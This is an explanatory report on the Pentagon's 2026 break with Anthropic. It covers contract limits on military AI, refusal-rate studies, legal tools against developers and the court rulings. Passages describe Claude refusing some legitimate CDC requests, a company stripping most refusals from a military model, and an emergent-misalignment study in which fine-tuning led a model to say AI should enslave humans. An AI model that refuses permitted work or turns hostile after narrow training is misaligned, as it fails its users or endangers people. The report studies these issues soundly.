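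A common format would probably have spared Palantir some of the rebuilding in Maven, but each new model would still have needed to be certified and tested for its particular mistakes. Wei and Shu promise continuity of policy, records and human authority, but not of performance, and their design allows for a "degraded" mode when a model is unavailable. A ministry could therefore pass their test and still receive worse analysis on the day it switched.

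The design also does not directly overcome refusals trained into a model's weights. State-owned software can block a model's answer but cannot make the model give one it was trained to withhold. The software could send the request to a different model, but this works only if another supplier has trained its model to comply.

Someone must also build and maintain the controlling software. Wei and Shu want the state to own it, but a ministry short of specialists would probably hire a contractor. If Palantir wrote the routing rules, the format and the logs, the Pentagon could change language models easily but would depend even more on Palantir. The modular designs that Hegseth ordered in January 2026 would help only if the department had staff able to take over the work.

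Wei and Shu describe their proposal as conceptual and report no experiment, so nobody can yet judge it by results. It adapts a method they call the Energetic Paradigm, whose inner workings they withhold as trade secrets, and Shu's listed affiliation is an institute named after the method. They list several subjects for further work, including ways to measure how well a system survives a change of supplier and how it performs under deception, poor communications or cloud failure. A headquarters could run a first test without access to the trade secrets. It could run a fixed set of staff tasks, replace the model, and count how many workflows still ran, how many answers changed and whether the logs remained complete. The move away from Claude was an opportunity to collect these figures.

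### One supplier or a few

Michael now says it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. This supports Anthropic's claim that Claude had no rival on the classified systems. It also makes Hegseth's position in February look weaker than he presented it. He told Anthropic's representatives that he had "many other vendors to choose from", but none of them yet had a frontier model running on those systems.

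Having several suppliers protects a ministry better against trouble with one of them than against trouble that affects them all. The table uses invented probabilities to show the chance that the ministry is left with no model. Each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out in a given year, independently of the others, because of a quarrel or a failed security check. There is also a 3 per cent chance of an event that removes every supplier at once, such as a flaw in hardware they all use.

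| Number of suppliers | Independent failures only | With a shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 3.0% |

Increasing the number of suppliers from one to three removes most of the risk, but adding three more removes almost none of the rest, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The calculation also assumes that every supplier's model is already installed and connected. That takes more than a signed agreement, as the months spent replacing Claude showed.

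Some problems could affect several AI suppliers at once. Developers depend heavily on a small group of chip makers and cloud companies, so models from different developers may run in the same data centre. Their models may also make similar mistakes because they were trained on similar material. The developers might all refuse to support a particular military use, in which case a ministry could not solve the problem by changing companies.

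A ministry that relies on one supplier can certify a second supplier's model and give it some of the real work, so that staff know how to use it. A ministry that relies on a small group of suppliers needs an alternative outside the group, such as an open-weight model run on its own machines. Such a model might perform worse than the best closed ones, and the ministry would need staff to maintain it.

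Expelling a supplier can ease the first dependence while worsening the second. Excluding Anthropic reduced the group of four frontier developers the Pentagon chose in July 2025 to three. The remaining companies know they could be expelled too, which may make them more compliant. But they also know that each expulsion leaves the Pentagon with fewer alternatives, so the last developers left would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had.

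## Limits on military use, in contracts and in models

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business after it insisted that its contract bar the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), Hegseth responded that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should set the limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any.

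### Four places for a limit

Limits on military use can come from the law, the contract, the developer's usage policy, or refusals the developer has trained into the model.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law and official policy | Congress, the president and the courts; the Pentagon for its own directives | Courts or commanders punish the people responsible |
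| Contract | Both parties together | The developer sues or ends the contract |
| Usage policy | The developer alone | The developer restricts the customer's access, if the contract lets it |
| Trained refusals | Whoever can retrain or alter the model | The request fails at once, unless the user finds wording that works |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a military analyst has bought phone location data and asks a model to list every US resident who attended a certain protest. The developer's usage policy forbids this, but the contract overrides the policy by permitting "any lawful use", and a Pentagon lawyer believes the request is lawful. The analyst is therefore allowed to make the request, but the model might still refuse, because the contract does not alter its weights. If instead the law forbids the request and the model complies, the analyst has the list within seconds, and any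 punishment depends on somebody finding out. The immediate outcome therefore depends on the model's response, and the law and the contract affect what happens later.

A model can refuse a request immediately, but with little information. It cannot check whether an analyst has a court order, so it may decline a lawful request and grant an unlawful one that sounds harmless. Developers usually combine refusals with other limits. In a statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) describes building principles such as human control into its models' behaviour, in addition to the restrictions in its Pentagon contract.

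### What "any lawful use" permits

The January 2026 strategy told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Department of War gave its purchasing chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and ordered tests of "objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. The "any lawful use" clause removes limits from the contract and the usage policy. The objectivity tests could also affect limits in the model itself, depending on whether officials count a refusal as a lack of objectivity.

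The Pentagon has a serious case for the clause. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. A developer can rewrite its usage policy overnight, and a commander cannot plan an operation around a rule that may change before the operation starts. If each of the eight suppliers set its own limits, staff would also have to remember which model they may use for which task. Anthropic's side can answer that the law was written for slower tools, and that the Pentagon writes some of the rules meant to restrain it.

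The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The 2023 revision also set up a senior-level oversight group, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023).

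A language model that proposes targets for a person to approve generally falls outside that definition, so the directive places few limits on the Pentagon's main use of such models so far. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, has asked the Pentagon who is responsible for reducing civilian harm from autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. There is also some doubt whether violating an internal directive would make a use unlawful, since it is not a statute.

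The Pentagon's policy is also changing. In April 2026 the department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

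On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rewrite was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a modest update to the definitions. Any revision matters to developers because an "any lawful use" clause follows the rules as they change. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, a company that signed such a clause in May has also agreed to the looser version, without a new negotiation. A statute would be harder to change. The Arms Control Today article reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a committee vote does not make them law.

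The Pentagon has less power to change surveillance rules by itself. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires court approval for much electronic surveillance inside the country, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce civilian law. None of these clearly stops an agency from buying information that a company sells. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data commercially and did not believe it needed a warrant.

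Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current law leaves loopholes of this kind, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. AI makes the loophole more important. Records bought on millions of people used to be of limited use to an agency without enough analysts to read them, but a model can compare the records and pick out individuals with little human effort. The agency could therefore learn far more from the same legal purchase.

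### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI agreed to let the military use its system for "all lawful purposes", with negotiated exceptions. The part of the contract that the company published in February bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not itself prohibit that use.

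OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", so a later change to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence about human control has no date. The full contract may contain a general clause that freezes the rules, and if so, publishing that clause would settle the question.

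OpenAI's second argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, whereas OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep fighting after losing its radio link. It is less persuasive for a weapon with a steady connection, or when a model in the cloud chooses the targets and a simpler program on the drone attacks them.

The surveillance terms are stronger than the weapons terms. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including through bought personal data, the gap Amodei had pointed out. Agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information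 about Americans that analysts come across while watching a foreigner. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei called the OpenAI deal "80% safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken over his company's work, and the charge fits the weapons terms much better than the amended surveillance terms.

In July OpenAI published principles for all its national security work. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats three contractual restrictions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The principles are more permissive about weapons. OpenAI will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but it does not require a human decision for each action. People can instead decide beforehand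 what type of target the system may attack, where, and for how long. The principles do not forbid offensive operations or targeting work, though targeting work needs closer review.

A swarm of drones that attacked any radar inside a given area for two hours could therefore satisfy the principles, although many readers would take "no directing of autonomous weapons" to exclude it. OpenAI considers the two texts consistent, but this is true only if "autonomous" means that nobody has set the weapon's limits, which is narrower than the Pentagon's definition. OpenAI's principles and the Pentagon's 2023 directive take similar positions on what counts as human judgement, and both depend on the word "appropriate".

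The principles go further than the law on automated decisions about individuals. They rule out systems that determine on their own that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention.

Google and xAI have published less about their limits on military use. Google removed a promise not to build weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy mostly required customers to obey the law and not to harm people or property. Neither document shows what the companies accepted for classified networks, where the May 2026 agreements provide for "lawful operational use". Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, did not respond to questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

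The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. But Emil Michael told CNBC that guardrails are "negotiable" and that companies have different views on them, which suggests the terms differ. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's deal requires use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law. Newsmax reports that one unnamed company's agreement calls for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The two reports may describe the same contract. Warren (2026), another Democratic senator, complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits or only Anthropic's wish to enforce them.

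### Who would notice a breach

A developer can enforce a contract only if it learns of a breach. Anthropic could not read the risk scores that Claude's monitor recorded. OpenAI says it negotiated a better position. It runs its own safety software on the classified service, can update the filters, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. It expects these arrangements to let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

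This is a real improvement, but the filters check only prompts and answers. A request to compare the movements of 40 phones looks the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or people in Ohio. OpenAI conceded in its July principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. An engineer with a security clearance who found a breach could not describe it in public, and would have to go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive in an April letter that harmful use of classified systems might happen without their knowledge.

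If OpenAI proved a breach, its stated remedy would be to end the contract. Trump's June memorandum could make that harder. It calls for contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The government has good reason to want this, because a company that switched off a planning system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But a developer that found a breach might need the government's permission to stop supplying its system.

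The Pentagon's own staff are in the best position to notice misuse, but there are few of them. Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Officials on four said their system's requirements did not align with the department's non-binding tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The division that teaches those tenets had permission to employ 10 people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The survey covered too few projects to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortage is stronger evidence because the division serves the whole department.

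In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced tools, training and expertise for government oversight bodies. This could help people who lack the skills to inspect an AI system, but inspectors would also be learning about the technology from one of the companies they inspect.

### The contract records

The fullest evidence of what the Pentagon asked for is more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these records, which cover the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". Officials blacked out much of the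 text. Only one of the contracts released by September, OpenAI's, concerned the classified networks, so the records cannot show whether its rivals accepted stricter or looser terms.

The document that attracted the most attention was P00003, an amendment to OpenAI's agreement in which the Pentagon asks for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

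OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that OpenAI accepted the phrase. OpenAI says that the released file is an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it before signing. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

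The records show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI attributed the phrase to the department even in its denial, but not that OpenAI agreed to this or built such a model. The signed paper and the lawyer's first answer make agreement plausible, but an agency can easily release the wrong version of a much-amended contract. A complete signed copy of P00003 would show whether OpenAI agreed.

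Even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase, "minimal" would not have set a specific refusal rate. A model could have a minimal refusal rate if it answered every proper question from a bomb-disposal team and still declined to help plan a massacre. Answering the bomb-disposal team would be compatible with OpenAI's public promise not to supply "guardrails off" models, but that promise would mean very little if the model also helped plan the massacre.

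### How often models refuse military questions

The military has a practical reason to want models that answer questions about violence. Soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend themselves against them. A model that refuses to explain how an ambush works because the question mentions killing is no help to a sergeant trying to keep a patrol alive. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, set out to measure how often this happens. All of them work at EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models.

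The researchers built three sets of questions. Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 without help from AI. A model generated another 1,047 across 62 military subjects, and three other models produced 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. They put all the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged whether each flagged answer was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

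| Model | Veterans' questions answered | Veterans' questions refused | Machine-written variations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 72.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 68.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 15.9% |
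| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8% | 98.2% | 16.1% |

The public model that answered the most questions from American veterans came from a Chinese company, DeepSeek. Models differ so much that the choice of supplier can matter more to a soldier than any clause about permitted uses. Refusal rates can also change with a single model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 per cent of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 17 per cent with it on. Every model in the table also answered more of the machine-written variations, which suggests that wording matters as well as subject.

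The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model might refuse as unsafe, so these figures do not measure how often soldiers meet refusals in ordinary work. The tests used public versions of the models, and the models on the classified networks may behave differently. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another 12.8 per cent of the responses were blank, probably because of a separate filter that a host could loosen. A response with none of the tell-tale phrases counted as an answer even if it was vague or wrong.

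FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that closed military models should aim for zero refusals, but their results do not justify going that far. They intended every question to be legitimate, so a model with good judgement could score the same as one that would help with anything. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A second set of questions, containing requests that an officer ought to reject, would show whether a military model still refuses them.

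### Does military training change a model's values?

Turchin and Denkenberger predicted that an AI developed for war would come to prefer violent methods. EdgeRunner's results allow a limited check, because one of its military-tuned models, EdgeRunner 20B, was built from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The original refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions and the military version 96.7 per cent, so further training on military material barely changed how often the model refused them.

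The company then made a version with most of the refusals removed. It answered 69.5 per cent of the questions instead of 3.0 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. A ministry that has the weights can therefore remove most refusals with little loss of ability. But the scores measure knowledge and skill, and a model could keep both while becoming more willing to deceive or to recommend an attack.

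Studies outside the military field give more reason for concern. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that even training on ordinary, harmless material could weaken a model's safety behaviour, though this did not happen with EdgeRunner 20B.

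In one of Betley's comparisons, the users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a class on computer security, and the wider change did not appear. The code was equally flawed, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. Training a model on open, lawful questions about weapons may resemble the security class, while training it to mislead an enemy, or to comply with orders it would previously have recognised as criminal, may resemble the original experiment. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change, so a ministry that looked for it could probably correct it.

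These studies support the idea that narrow training can change how a model behaves in other areas, but not the claim that training on military subjects does this more than training on other subjects. None of them tests whether a model trained for war chooses force where talks would work. Researchers could test that by training one copy of a model to plan strikes and another to plan supplies, then giving both the same invented border disputes. Graders who did not know which copy was which would count how often each recommended an attack.

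## What a government can do to a developer that refuses

When Google pulled out of a Pentagon AI project in 2018, the government imposed no formal penalty. Project Maven had begun a year earlier to identify people and vehicles in drone footage automatically, and Google supplied software and engineering help. After the work became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end it, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir. That autumn Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, but in 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies for the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion.

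The Pentagon could let Google go because other companies could analyse images, and because Google let its contract run out rather than forbid particular uses of a product the armed forces already relied on. In 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude, then the only frontier model on the classified networks, but with two conditions. The Pentagon responded much more forcefully than it had to Google.

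### Four tools in order of force

| Tool | Main legal basis | What the government can obtain | Publicly known use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking business elsewhere | Ordinary purchasing law | A different supplier | Google's work on Maven, though Google chose to leave |
| Exclusion from contracts | Debarment rules and two supply-chain statutes | Removal of the company's products from government work | Anthropic, 2026 |
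| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Priority delivery of what the company sells | Orders to report information, 2023–24; a threat against Anthropic, 2026 |
| Seizure or nationalisation | Wartime statutes or a new act of Congress | Possession or ownership of the company's assets | None |

A government can take its business elsewhere without making any finding about national security. Most US federal contracts let the government end the work whenever it chooses and pay for what the supplier has already done. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the Pentagon can also tell a main contractor not to use a particular subcontractor on a given contract. Either step costs the developer some revenue but does not affect its other customers.

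Debarment shuts a company out of new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. Officials normally have to give notice and show a cause such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and they may not use debarment as punishment. The supply-chain statutes are meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage government systems. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), the only publicly reported use of either statute before 2026 was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies.

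Unlike these measures, the Defense Production Act can, within limits, make a developer supply the government. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and it lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of everyone else's. It does not cover employment contracts, so it cannot force an engineer to stay. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can usually reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale.

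The president could therefore probably make Anthropic deliver an existing version of Claude ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less certain that he could make Anthropic deliver Claude without its usage policy, or retrain the model to remove refusals. Anthropic could argue that the policy is one of its regular terms and that a retrained model is a new product. The government could reply that Anthropic already makes a version with fewer restrictions for national security customers, so removing two more would be a small change. No court has decided the question. The government has used the act on AI developers only to obtain information. President Biden issued an order under it in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

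Seizure has the weakest legal footing. In 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Older mobilisation statutes still let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, though one of them applies only in war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote these statutes for factories, whereas an AI developer often rents its data centres, and its most valuable property is a set of model weights that fits on a few disks.

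A compulsory national project would probably need a new law from Congress. The Constitution would still require the government to pay fair compensation for what it took, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this can apply to trade secrets. The compensation could be enormous, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling only part of its shares, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The government could instead buy shares by agreement, as it did in 2025 when it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. But neither purchase nor seizure would oblige the researchers to stay and train the next model.

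### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

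Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both restrictions partly on technical grounds. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but the Pentagon took the offer to mean that a commander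 might have to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers military systems and the second that it is essential to the military. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

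At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google supply the Pentagon and also provide Anthropic's cloud computing, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the servers it runs on.

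Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. They relied on both supply-chain statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and the differences between them later decided the lawsuits.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 law, passed after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
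| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Any federal agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data or other manipulation |
| Advance notice to the company | None | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Outcome for Anthropic | A California court struck the designation down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

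That same morning Michael emailed Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in the four-page memo that gave the government's reasons for the designation.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's best argument, which holds even if Anthropic means no harm, is that a commander needs to know before an operation begins whether a system will follow instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and Claude had already refused some requests from government users. In 2025 the commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a software supplier,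 although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). She added that the software might contain limits the government did not know about. Testing cannot rule that out completely, so the Pentagon has to trust its supplier's intentions. If a supplier openly disagrees with the government about which lawful operations are acceptable, elected leaders can reasonably claim that the decision is theirs and that they should not have to rely on the supplier's goodwill.

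In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company objects to the use of a law against hostile saboteurs on an American firm that had written its restrictions openly into its terms. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it. Anthropic says Hegseth went further because of what the company had said in public. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

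Both statutes require officials to consider whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Swingle said the Pentagon skipped milder steps because it had to act quickly. The six-month phase-out weakens this argument, because the Pentagon kept using Claude during a war. But the Pentagon could reasonably have wanted to stop contractors from building Claude into new systems while it replaced the old ones.

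Four trade associations supported Anthropic. Their brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), argues that if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding, the safeguards Congress wrote into purchasing law protect nobody, and that technology companies would then reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Many of the associations' members had used Claude in products they sold to the government, or to help create those products, and did not know whether they had to rebuild them. The associations were protecting their members' business, but one also represents AI model developers, some of which might have gained customers from Anthropic's exclusion.

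### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing before acting. She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

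She based her reasoning about motive on timing. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a security clearance and had only praise for Claude's performance. Nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

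The government also damaged its case by telling Lin that it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights were. She took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation, even though Hegseth had offered that deal three days earlier. She also noted that agencies kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

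Lin did not order the Pentagon to resume using Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means. She rejected a separate claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review the section 4713 designation. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

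On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. He said that section 4713 does not imply hostility, unlike section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", and he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostility. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by the time of the ruling the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

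The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would work. It reasoned that checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and costly, and that he could choose to make a "clean break". The judges doubted that the label had done much extra harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion, the National Law Review reports. They held that a chance to respond afterwards was fair when the government had to move fast. The Pentagon had considered an appeal from Anthropic and rejected it in June, according to the legal news service MLex.

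Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

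The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "adversary". But the majority's reading is broad enough to cover every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. The National Law Review suggests that even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could qualify. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security in each case, but judges who defer to him on that question would rarely overrule him.

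The two courts disagree most sharply about motive, although the two designations rested on nearly identical documents. The D.C. majority found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, and observed that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal. Lin could similarly observe that the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for years. The Pentagon's new demand in autumn 2025 best explains why it dropped Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. That wider ban could not make any weapon more reliable. It was not part of the section 4713 designation, so the D.C. Circuit could uphold the designation without defending the ban.

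### Since the September ruling

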